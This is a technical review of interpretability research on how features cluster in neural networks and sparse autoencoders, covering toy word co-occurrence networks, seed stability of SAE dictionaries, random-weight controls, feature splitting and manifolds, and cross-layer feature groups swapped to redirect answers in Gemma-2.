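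To test when trained networks use each method, Prieto and colleagues gave them 12 artificial features that behaved like months, each tending to fire with its neighbours in the calendar. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle in calendar order. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs. With 12, each feature's direction was perpendicular to all the others.

### Words from Wikipedia

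For more realistic data, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after dropping words such as "the" and "of". Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network is trained to compress this list and reconstruct it. Each word is one feature, so the researchers know exactly what the features are and can read each one's direction from the weights, without an SAE.

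With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters for categories such as sports, verbs and proper names. Within a larger group of science words, those for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed their own clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but came back when the researchers added weight decay. The theory predicts this, because having few dimensions and using weight decay both favour sharing.

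The evidence for these clusters is visual, however. It consists of UMAP plots of the 4,000 most frequent words, coloured by categories that a language model proposed and the researchers corrected. The plots look similar with t-SNE and a third method, PaCMAP, but the paper gives no clustering score or comparison with chance. The change between settings is better evidence than any single plot, because the mapping method stayed the same.

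The results for months don't depend on these maps. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and the principal components of the raw data place the months on a circle. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the learned directions for the months formed the same circle. A decoder with no ReLU recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. This suggests that the network stores the months much as the linear theory describes.

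The interference can help the network recover individual words. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network recovers it with a strength of just 0.2. Words such as "December" add much of the missing strength, and in 81% of the samples containing "Christmas", the other words bring its strength closer to 1. "Beatles" has almost no strength on its own, but the network recovers it with an R² above 0.5 on real text, where the band members' surnames tend to appear nearby. If these surnames appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU reduce the false output for "Beatles".

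In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 reached that level only with a nonlinear (ReLU) decoder, which presumably leaves more than half the vocabulary below the threshold. Constructive interference therefore explains part of the geometry, and the older account of interference as noise still applies to much of the rest. Prieto and colleagues don't have a full theory of when each dominates.

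### Badly recovered words in sensible clusters

A word can be positioned near related words even if the network barely stores it. Prieto and colleagues separately plotted the words with an R² below 0.3, and these still clustered by meaning. They attribute this to the network learning the main patterns of co-occurrence and projecting every word onto them. A rare medical word then lands among the other medical words because it appears in the same passages, even if the network's output does not reveal whether that word was present. The two features with weights of 1/√2 are the extreme case, because their positions are identical and they cannot be told apart.

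This weakens the inference from clusters to knowledge. A cluster of biology features suggests that a model has learned which things occur together in biology texts, but it doesn't show that the model stores facts about them or even represents each of them accurately. The bag-of-words network has a biology cluster although it has received only lists of words. It could not have learned from them whether a virus infects a cell or a cell infects a virus.

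The warning applies less directly to an SAE dictionary. Every word in the bag-of-words network has a direction by design, however poorly the network recovers it, but a concept that a language model barely represents may never get its own dictionary entry. Even so, a feature's neighbours mainly indicate the contexts in which it appears.

### Correlated features that stay apart

Features that fire together do not always end up close together. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify the largest of several inputs after compressing them. In the version with seven inputs and two dimensions, they compared independent inputs, inputs linked in pairs that fired together, and inputs arranged in a ring in which neighbours tended to fire together. The linked pairs ended up at right angles rather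 than close together, which agrees with the 2022 results.

The difference probably comes from how much the partners share. In the data of Elhage and colleagues, partners fire at the same time but with independent strengths. If they fire on 5% of inputs, the correlation between their strengths is only about 0.74, so a network that merges them loses information. Keeping partners apart matters even more when the network must find the largest input, because it has to compare them. In the bag-of-words data, a word is either present or absent, so merging partners loses no information about strength.

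Closeness does not prove that features occur together more often than chance, either. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath in which two uncorrelated features can end up with nearly equal weights of about 1/√2 if both are important and fire often. This fits the one-third rule above, since independent features that each fire on half of all inputs fire together on a third of the inputs where either one fires. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the data and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

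### Whether training runs agree

If correlations in the data determine how features are arranged, networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. They compared the cosines between all the features in one network with those in the other, which ignores any overall rotation. The arrangements varied widely with independent inputs. They were more alike with linked pairs and nearly identical with the ring.

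The researchers also checked whether the similarity affects behaviour. They searched for small changes to an input that made one network give the wrong answer, then tried the same changes on the other network. The changes also worked on the other network 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with linked pairs and 98% with the ring.

They found similar agreement in image classifiers that they trained on four sets of photographs. The features were the directions that the final layer uses for each class. Directions for related classes, such as "cat" and "dog", tended to lie closer together than those for unrelated classes. Across data sets and layer widths, the pattern of cosines between these directions in one run correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 with the pattern in another. These networks are far more realistic than the toy ones, though they are not language models and the features are known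 classes.

Models trained on similar text could form the same clusters because the text has the same correlations, whether or not any of the models uses the clusters as units. Finding the same clusters in several models is therefore weaker evidence about how the models work than it may seem.

### Other explanations

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, also start from co-occurrence but do not need interference or a ReLU. They study word embeddings, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them together, and PᵢPⱼ the probability expected by chance. With enough dimensions, the dot product of the two vectors is approximately

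(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

One measure of co-occurrence is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts. If co-occurrence between months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, their predicted representations lie on a circle with smaller ripples added. The predicted shapes closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model.

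The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which also affects many other words. January and February can still lie close together because both occur with the same winter words. More generally, two features may become neighbours without ever firing together, as long as they fire with the same other features.

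The two accounts differ on what should happen when a model has plenty of space. In the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, closeness is a way to save space and weight, and it disappears as the network gets wider. In word embeddings, the closeness remains because the training objective rewards matching co-occurrence statistics. Comparing language models of different widths might show which account fits them better, although wider models may also store more features.

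In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the symmetry account from circles to other shapes, including a prism for musical chords and a sphere for stars. In five of the seven language models they examined, the activations for celestial objects had the structure that the theory predicts for points on a sphere. So far, this line of work explains the arrangement within one family of words, such as months, but not why a whole dictionary might divide into groups for different subjects.

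A model may also arrange its representations by meaning because a task requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using data in which no pair of cities appeared more than once. Its city vectors still contained a map. When the researchers kept only the two map coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing only those coordinates reduced it to 22%. Nearby cities have similar vectors in this network because it uses their positions to calculate directions, a function that co-occurrence alone would not give the geometry.

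In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of feature groups that does not depend on co-occurrence. They study the eigenspaces of the matrix F = WWᵀ. Each eigenspace is a subspace in which F multiplies every vector by the same number. They prove that if the features use up all of a network's capacity, each feature lies entirely in one eigenspace. Because the eigenspaces are perpendicular, features in different eigenspaces cannot interfere with each other.

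In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. For these five vectors, F has the eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 on the axis. A feature's share of a dimension is its squared length divided by its eigenvalue, which gives 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each feature on the axis. The total is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions. In 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, the total was also close to the number of dimensions, as the proof requires.

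However, the features in these groups do not point in similar directions. The cosine between "rock" and "paper" is −½, so a method that groups features by cosine would separate them. The theory also does not distinguish the word clusters that Prieto and colleagues describe. When a network recovers its features by projecting onto principal components, F multiplies every vector by 1, so all 10,000 words belong to a single eigenspace, whether they concern sports or chemistry. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed only in toy networks that features use up the capacity, and mostly with features that fire independently. When features fire independently, they are grouped by chance.

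### The distance from toy networks to language models

Unlike a language model, the bag-of-words network has no word order, no attention and only one layer of compression, and it uses the same weights to store and recover its features. The most important difference may be how much text it represents at once. It stores all the words from 20 lines or paragraphs in a single vector, whereas a language model has a vector for every token. Features in a language model interfere only if they are active on the same token, and the features for many words in the same document never are. In the bag-of-words data, longer samples made linear recovery more effective, so the theory may apply less strongly to features that are active for only one token at a time.

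Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer. But they trained it to list, at every position, all the words that had appeared so far. This task forces each vector to hold a bag of words, so the result is weak evidence about transformers that predict the next token.

It is also unclear how many features a real model represents per dimension. The clusters were clear with 50 words per dimension and weaker with 12.5. The dictionary that Li and colleagues studied in Gemma-2-2b has about 7 features per dimension, but the researchers who trained the dictionary chose that number, and the model may represent many more. Weight decay could encourage features to share dimensions even if the model is not short of them.

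## How much of the clustering comes from the sparse autoencoder

Most of the evidence on clusters of features depends on SAEs, which are themselves trained networks. An SAE starts from random weights, researchers choose its size, and its training favours solutions with few active features. Any of these could create groups that do not exist in the language model.

At least one cluster came from the SAE itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a tight cluster of features that almost never fired. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread traced it to a detail of the SAE, which subtracted a constant vector from the activations before passing them to the encoder, the part that computes the strength of each feature. As a result, neurons that were nearly always inactive gave the encoder a constant input. Whenever training pushed a feature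 to fire less, the encoder put weights of the opposite sign on these inputs, so all such features turned in the same direction.

### Retraining with a different seed

The simplest check is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed, which sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Two SAEs may list the same features in a different order, so they paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000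 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Many of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments inside words. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries had a smaller proportion of features in common, and longer training increased that proportion. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each token, depended more on the seed than SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty.

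Paulo and Belrose also learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Repeating the lobe study on Gemma Scope SAEs from other layers would therefore not show whether the lobes still appear with a different seed.

Some structure persists across training runs even when individual features do not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less often, and more of them responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did. Yet the unstable features of one run spanned much the same subspace as those of another.

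Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They placed 80 true features in general position in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe points in a plane and different runs found different sets. But the subspace in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, which is much too broad for a cluster about one subject.

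Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M and measured each feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features tended to be more stable, although they had expected isolated features to be more stable because every run would have to find them. In random pairs of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had the more crowded neighbourhood 82% of the time.

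A crowded feature might have a close match merely because many directions lie nearby, so the researchers ran two checks. When they rotated the other dictionary at random, crowding no longer predicted which features had the best matches. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This is good evidence that dense neighbourhoods contain much the same features from run to run. However, the share of stable features fell from 64% to 3% when the SAE used 256 features per token instead of 64, and all three seed studies kept the training data in a fixed order.

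None of these studies clustered the features from each run and compared the groups, and nobody else appears to have published that comparison. The coarse lobes would probably persist across runs, since a dictionary with different features for source code would still have many that fire in source code. Small clusters are less certain to persist, because a few features that the runs don't share can make up much of a small cluster.

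### Language models with random weights

A cluster that recurs with every seed could still come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Some versions kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random weights throughout. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that tokens had no consistent representation.

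They then scored automatic descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed activations roughly as well for randomised models as for trained ones. For the 70-million-parameter model, the randomised versions had lower description scores than the trained one.

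However, features in the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while those in the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. One possible reason for the high scores is that text is already sparse, since any given word is usually absent, and a random network largely preserves that sparsity. A feature for a single word is also easy to describe.

Clear labels are therefore weak evidence that a model learned the clusters they describe. Suppose a random model has one feature for the token "virus" and another for "vaccine". Both will fire in the same documents because people use the two words together. A method based on co-occurrence will then group them, and the group will look medical. A split between code and prose would probably also appear in a random model. But if the embeddings are random too, there is little reason for the directions of "virus"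 and "vaccine" to be similar, so the match between lobes and directions is better evidence of learning than the lobes alone. Heap and colleagues did not cluster their features, so these results for random models remain predictions.

The stability of features across seeds distinguishes trained models from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but feature descriptions could still score highly.

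Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They worked on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the same layer as the lobe study. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. They tested how well a single feature could identify things like a person's profession, a programming language or the topic of a news story. With 225 active features per token, the frozen and the ordinary SAE both had an accuracy of 0.70. Features can therefore pick out subjects even when their directions cluster no more than random vectors do. The learned directions did improve reconstruction. With 160 active features, the ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance and the frozen one 58%.

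In a looser version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This version explained 79% of the variance, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. But it is a poor null model for clusters, because a whole group of features that started perpendicular could still move enough to have cosines of 0.36 with one another.

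### Near-copies from larger dictionaries

Feature splitting, as with the base64 features in Anthropic's dictionaries, makes the number of related features depend on the dictionary's size. For example, a large dictionary may have features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general (*Tree SAE*, 2026).

A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a model represents each punctuation mark as a shared direction of length 1 plus a detail of length ½ specific to that mark, perpendicular to the shared direction and to the other details. A small dictionary may have room only for the shared direction. A larger one could represent a comma with two features, one for punctuation and one for the detail, with strengths 1 and ½, or with a single combined feature of strength √1.25, about 1.12. The second option uses one active feature instead of two and a total strength of 1.12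 instead of 1.5, so training favours it whether the SAE limits the number of active features or penalises their total strength. The same applies to every other mark, and any two of the combined features have a cosine of 1/1.25, or 0.8.

These features form a very tight cluster. Their closeness is real, since the model's activations for the marks are also similar, but the number of features in the cluster depends on the dictionary. Researchers disagree about what the split features are. They may be separate features that the model packs close together and a small dictionary merges. Alternatively, the model may combine a few basic features, with the SAE storing each common combination as a new entry. Both descriptions fit the activations in the example equally well.

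Splitting can also distort a search for larger groups. If a graph links each feature to its ten nearest neighbours, a feature with ten near-copies links only to those. A clustering algorithm may then return many small groups of near-copies and miss a wider grouping by subject.

A related problem, called absorption, leaves gaps in general features. *Tree SAE* describes a feature for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once a more specific feature covers that name. Shi and colleagues describe the opposite problem in dictionaries with too few entries, which merge features that often occur together. Both problems make the features available for clustering depend on the size of the dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting and absorption from conditions that any optimal sparse dictionary must meet, so more careful training would not necessarily remove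 them.

Splitting does not always continue as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes toy networks with 64 neurons and dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. The number of features levelled off in larger dictionaries when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising when it was weak. Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their dictionaries for Pythia-70M, so the problem may be smaller in dictionaries of that size than the examples suggest.

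Hierarchical SAEs deal with splitting by building the groups into the architecture. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general feature its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child features. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child per parent fires at a time. The SAE thus represents "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b, one parent feature responded to marriage, and its children to divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

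The hierarchical SAE reduced absorption and duplication. Between English sentences and their French translations, an ordinary SAE's eight strongest features on the last token differed by an average of 9.8 features out of a possible 16, compared with 8.4 for the hierarchical SAE. But the families of features are not evidence that the model has such groups, because the design gives every parent the same number of children. Clustering only the parents might be more informative, since that would exclude the near-copies.

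### Continuous concepts

Some concepts, such as temperature, the year or the day of the week, vary continuously or in a cycle. A model may represent them as a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. Larger SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the fit kept improving up to dozens of features. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.71 when eight are evenly spaced around a circle, and 0.97 when there are 24. A clustering algorithm could find a dense group of 24 features even though the data contain only one concept.

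Michaud and colleagues did not determine how often SAEs trained on real models divide a single manifold among many features. In an unfavourable simulation, one common manifold took up so many of an SAE's 100 million features that the SAE represented only 3 million distinct ones. But when they trained SAEs on points that also varied in distance from the centre, the features did not divide up the manifold like this.

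Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the effect in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with five types of SAE. They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold:

- Capture: a few features span the subspace that contains the whole manifold, and the same features fire at every point on it.
- Shattering: each feature fires only on its own part of the manifold.
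- Dilution: many features with overlapping ranges fire together, and no small group accounts for the whole.

The SAEs mostly showed dilution: reconstructing a manifold took many more features than it had dimensions, and single features covered only parts of it. In the manifold for calendar years, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. The manifolds also affected the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the predictions changed smoothly.

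The features in a cluster of this kind divide up a manifold, and each one stands for some of the values of a single variable, like a mark on a ruler. Removing a "Tuesday" feature damages one value. The parts of a module make different contributions to a job and have to work together to do it, so removing one may stop the whole job. The SAE also has some freedom in where it places the boundaries between features, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest explains part of the disagreement between seeds.

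Cosines can miss these groups, because features for distant parts of a manifold may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore modelled which features fire together, using

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it does not. The term hᵢ accounts for how often the feature fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features once the model has accounted for all the others. Features that capture a manifold together tend to have positive links. Features that take turns have negative ones, so a strong link of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same group.

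The researchers tested five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The J values and the conditional probability of firing together separated the three groups most clearly, while cosine and ordinary correlation failed. Nine features are a small sample, and the evidence is a set of heat maps. The failure of cosine is compatible with the lobe study, where features with similar directions shared contexts on average, because an average relation need not identify the members of a particular group. When the researchers applied the J values to a whole dictionary, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty about scientific measurements.

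### Whether nearby features interact

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a formula for how strongly two features interact within an SAE's reconstruction:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between the features, πᵢⱼ is how often they fire on the same token, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths when they do. Two near-copies with a cosine of 0.9 that fire together on 0.01% of tokens have an interaction of 0.00009 if M is 1. Two features with a cosine of only 0.1 that fire together on 5% of tokens have an interaction of 0.005, about 55 times as much. Near neighbours may often resemble the first pair. In the dictionaries of Lim and colleagues, the strengths of a feature and its nearest neighbour had a median correlation of at most 0.03 across tokens.

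The design of the SAE also affects which features end up close. Costa and Tolooshams prove that a simple SAE, with the same unit-length directions in its encoder and decoder and no biases, tends to make features perpendicular if they fire together. The proof assumes a fixed set of active features with nearly optimal strengths. Their experiments on Pythia-160M agree with the proof and show that biases and separate encoder directions allow more overlap. The relation between firing together and lying close could therefore change with the type of SAE, even for the same language model.

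The formula describes how features combine in the reconstruction, not what they do in the model. Cosines are also an unreliable guide to how features affect later layers. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) describes how two earlier features can jointly activate a later one although neither points in a direction similar to the later feature's.

### Controls for separating the model from the dictionary

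Several controls could help to tell whether a cluster belongs to the model:

| Control | Possible source of the cluster | Result that would point to the model |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds and a new data order | The SAE's random start | The group reappears, even if some of its features differ |
| A language model with random weights | The training text | The group disappears or becomes much weaker |
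| Random, frozen decoder directions | The way the SAE assigns features to directions | The match between meaning and position is much closer in the ordinary SAE |
| Several dictionary sizes and SAE types, with near-copies merged | Splitting | The group keeps its subject as its number of features changes |
| The dimension of the group, and which of its features fire together | One continuous concept | The group spans many dimensions, and its features often fire together |

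Groups are hard to compare across seeds if more than half the features have no match. One way around this is to compare the text the groups respond to. A researcher could assign each passage to the group with the largest share of its features firing, do the same for another seed, and compute the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the two assignments. This would use every feature without matching any. The researcher would also need to run the random-weight control, because the text alone could make the two dictionaries agree.

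For the lobes, the frozen control would take fairly little work, since Korznikov and colleagues have already trained such SAEs on the right layer of Gemma-2-2b. Their dictionaries have 73,728 features instead of 16,384, so a fair comparison would use an ordinary SAE of the same size. A more demanding control leaves the dictionary out of the final test. The researcher removes the subspace that the cluster spans from the model's own activations and checks whether the predictions change as the cluster's label implies. For comparison, the researcher also removes a random subspace with the same dimension and variance.

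## Groups of features that fire together across layers

The clusters of SAE features described so far each lie within one layer, and researchers found most of them by observing a model without changing it. But a model uses many layers to answer a question, so the features behind one answer are probably spread across several layers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) traced groups of features through the layers of Gemma-2-2b, then swapped one group for another to see whether the answer changed as expected. The answer changed as expected in at least 90% of cases for facts about countries, but much less often for changes to verbs.

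### From one prompt to a set of groups

The method starts from a single prompt. One example states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then stops at "The capital city of China is". At every layer, an SAE from the Gemma Scope collection gives the strengths of 16,384 features on each token. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five strongest on at least one token.
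2. Link two of these features in adjacent layers if their strengths across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, and any feature left without a link.
4. Treat all features that are connected, directly or through other features, as one group (a connected component, in the language of graph theory).

The correlation covers only the tokens of one prompt, here about 30, so it is a much narrower measure than co-occurrence in documents. Two features that fire only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent. If one of them also fires equally strongly on a second token, the correlation drops to about 0.7 and the two are not linked. A group is therefore roughly a list of rare features, across layers, that fire on the same tokens.

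The third step also makes the groups look more separate than they are in the model, because the algorithm removes features that fire in many contexts and could connect the groups. Such features matter, because in preliminary tests the model's output became incoherent when Deng and colleagues switched them off.

### Choosing the groups

A prompt yields many groups, but usually only two or three of them change the model's predictions much when ablated. The researchers decided partly by hand which of these stood for "China" and which for "capital city". Automatic descriptions of the features often didn't help. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as being about Scotland.

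For countries, they instead ablated each group and chose the ones that changed the top predictions in the most sensible way. The model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, "Madrid" is the top prediction at 39%, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome", so the model still produces a capital. Without the capital-city group, no answer gets more than 12%, and the top predictions are "the", "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

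The groups were fairly consistent between prompts. For example, the main China groups from the questions about capital and currency were identical. For countries and translation, the researchers kept only the features that a group had in common across prompts. No single group was enough for translation or verbs, so they combined several. For verbs, they also used a separate set for each pair of verb and change, because this gave the best results.

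### Swapping China for Nigeria

The swaps used a differently worded prompt, a request for China's capital city in at most two words. The researchers switched off the China group and raised the strength of each feature in the Nigeria group by a tenth of the highest value it had reached during data collection. The model then answered "Abuja", Nigeria's capital, with a probability of 87%.

Each question combines a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as capital city. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer when Deng and colleagues swapped the concept, the relation, or both.

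| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts: capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation: 11 English words into Spanish, French and German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes: synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalisation and first letter of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On country facts, the results for Gemma-2-9b were similar, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

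These figures somewhat overstate how well the swaps work. The researchers chose the amplification strengths that worked best on the same prompts they used for testing. Concept swaps for countries succeeded 96% of the time at a strength of 0.1, but only 54% at 0.2. An answer of up to five tokens also counted as correct if it contained the right word anywhere. When the researchers swapped the language of China for the capital of Nigeria, the most likely first token was "Lagos", but the full answer counted as correct because it also named Abuja. Also, 12 of the 270 concept swaps for countries have the same correct answer before and after, such as "English" for Britain and the United States. These problems don't come close to explaining a rate of 96%, but the lower rates in the table may be more typical of other tasks.

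Success rates for verb relations averaged 23% but varied widely. Swaps to "first letter" succeeded 81% of the time and swaps to capitalisation 31%, while swaps to synonym, antonym and past tense never succeeded. Deng and colleagues suggest that the country and translation groups work by making certain kinds of word more likely, such as names of currencies or words in German. That cannot work for synonyms, since almost any word is a synonym of something. Past tense applies to every verb, so the model may use a general mechanism in its attention heads instead of a separate store of past-tense words. When the researchers chose a separate strength for each relation, capitalisation rose to 50%, but past tense reached only 3% and synonym and antonym stayed at zero, so poor tuning is not the main reason for the failures.

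The first version of *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* covered only country facts, the task where the method works best overall. Results on the tasks added later suggest that the method finds things with a name or a characteristic set of answers, and often misses operations that apply to any word.

### Layers, single features and side effects

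Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer, as do all the groups for words and verbs. The relation groups are concentrated in later layers, with those for country facts and translation mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. Deng and colleagues interpret this as concrete things coming first and abstract relations later. But the prompt may explain part of the pattern. "China" is a word in the prompt, so the residual stream represents it from the start, whereas the model has to infer the relation from several words. A country that the prompt describes without naming might well appear later.

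Swapping whole groups worked better than swapping the single most influential feature of each. For country facts, swapping single features succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. The researchers conclude that the model represents concepts across many features, but one feature accounts for most of the success, and the full groups add 10 to 15 percentage points. Since the residual stream carries information forward, the SAE at each layer may have its own feature for "China". A group could then be mostly one signal recorded at successive layers, rather than features with different roles.

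To test for side effects, the researchers ablated groups and asked the model other questions, all of which it had answered correctly before.

| Ablated groups | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country groups are quite specific by this measure. But ablating the verb groups made the model fail on more than a quarter of the country questions, so those groups contain features that matter for much more than verbs. The test has only 103 different questions with short answers, so it could not detect damage to the model's writing or to most of its other knowledge. Developers trying to remove a whole subject would need to detect such damage.

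### What a few prompts reveal about stored knowledge

For each relation, Deng and colleagues used one prompt template to find the groups and another to test them, so the success of the swaps doesn't depend on the exact wording. But the country prompts cover only the same three facts about each country, so they don't show whether the China group matters when the model writes about Chinese history or food.

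The swaps also don't show where the model stores the facts. Replacing the word "China" with "Nigeria" in the prompt would produce "Abuja" too, although the word "Nigeria" doesn't contain the name of its capital. The features in the Nigeria group may likewise identify the country so that later layers can look up the answer. Ablating the China group led the model to name other capitals, which fits this reading. If the reading is correct, removing a country's group would make a fact harder to retrieve from the country's name but wouldn't erase the fact.

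The groups are also far narrower than a subject such as geography. An experiment on the class, order and family of 26 animals comes closer to covering a whole subject. An animal's group of features for the question about class generally lay inside its group for order, which lay inside its group for family. When the researchers clustered the animals by how many features their groups for family shared, the clusters matched the biological classes well, with some notable mistakes at the finer levels. This suggests that related animals share features, but not that there is a group for biology as a whole. The model answered these questions unreliably and steering worked poorly, so the researchers left the experiment out of their main results.

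### Comparing with random groups

Deng and colleagues don't report what happens when they swap random groups of features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports this comparison on the same model with another kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

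The researchers began with an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the answer on a particular prompt. They then measured each feature in the graph on four or five related prompts and grouped the features by the tokens on which they were most active. A feature that was always most active on "Texas" went into the "Texas" group. A feature that was most active on words such as "is" or "the" just before "capital" went into a group called "Say (capital)", because the feature seemed to promote the word "capital".

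For questions about US state capitals, swapping these groups redirected the answer in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer succeeded in 0.7%. The researchers also tried the features with the most influence on the answer, matched for total influence, and these succeeded in 4.2%. A swap counted as a success if any of several settings worked, but the random sets had a similar search. The groups did less well in some other domains:

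| Question | Labelled groups | Random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

In three of the four domains, the random sets suppressed the original answer more strongly than the labelled groups did. Losing the answer "Beijing" after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated features represented China. A change to "Abuja" is much stronger evidence, because random interference would hardly ever produce it. Deng and colleagues' swaps are therefore more convincing than their ablations, even without a random comparison.

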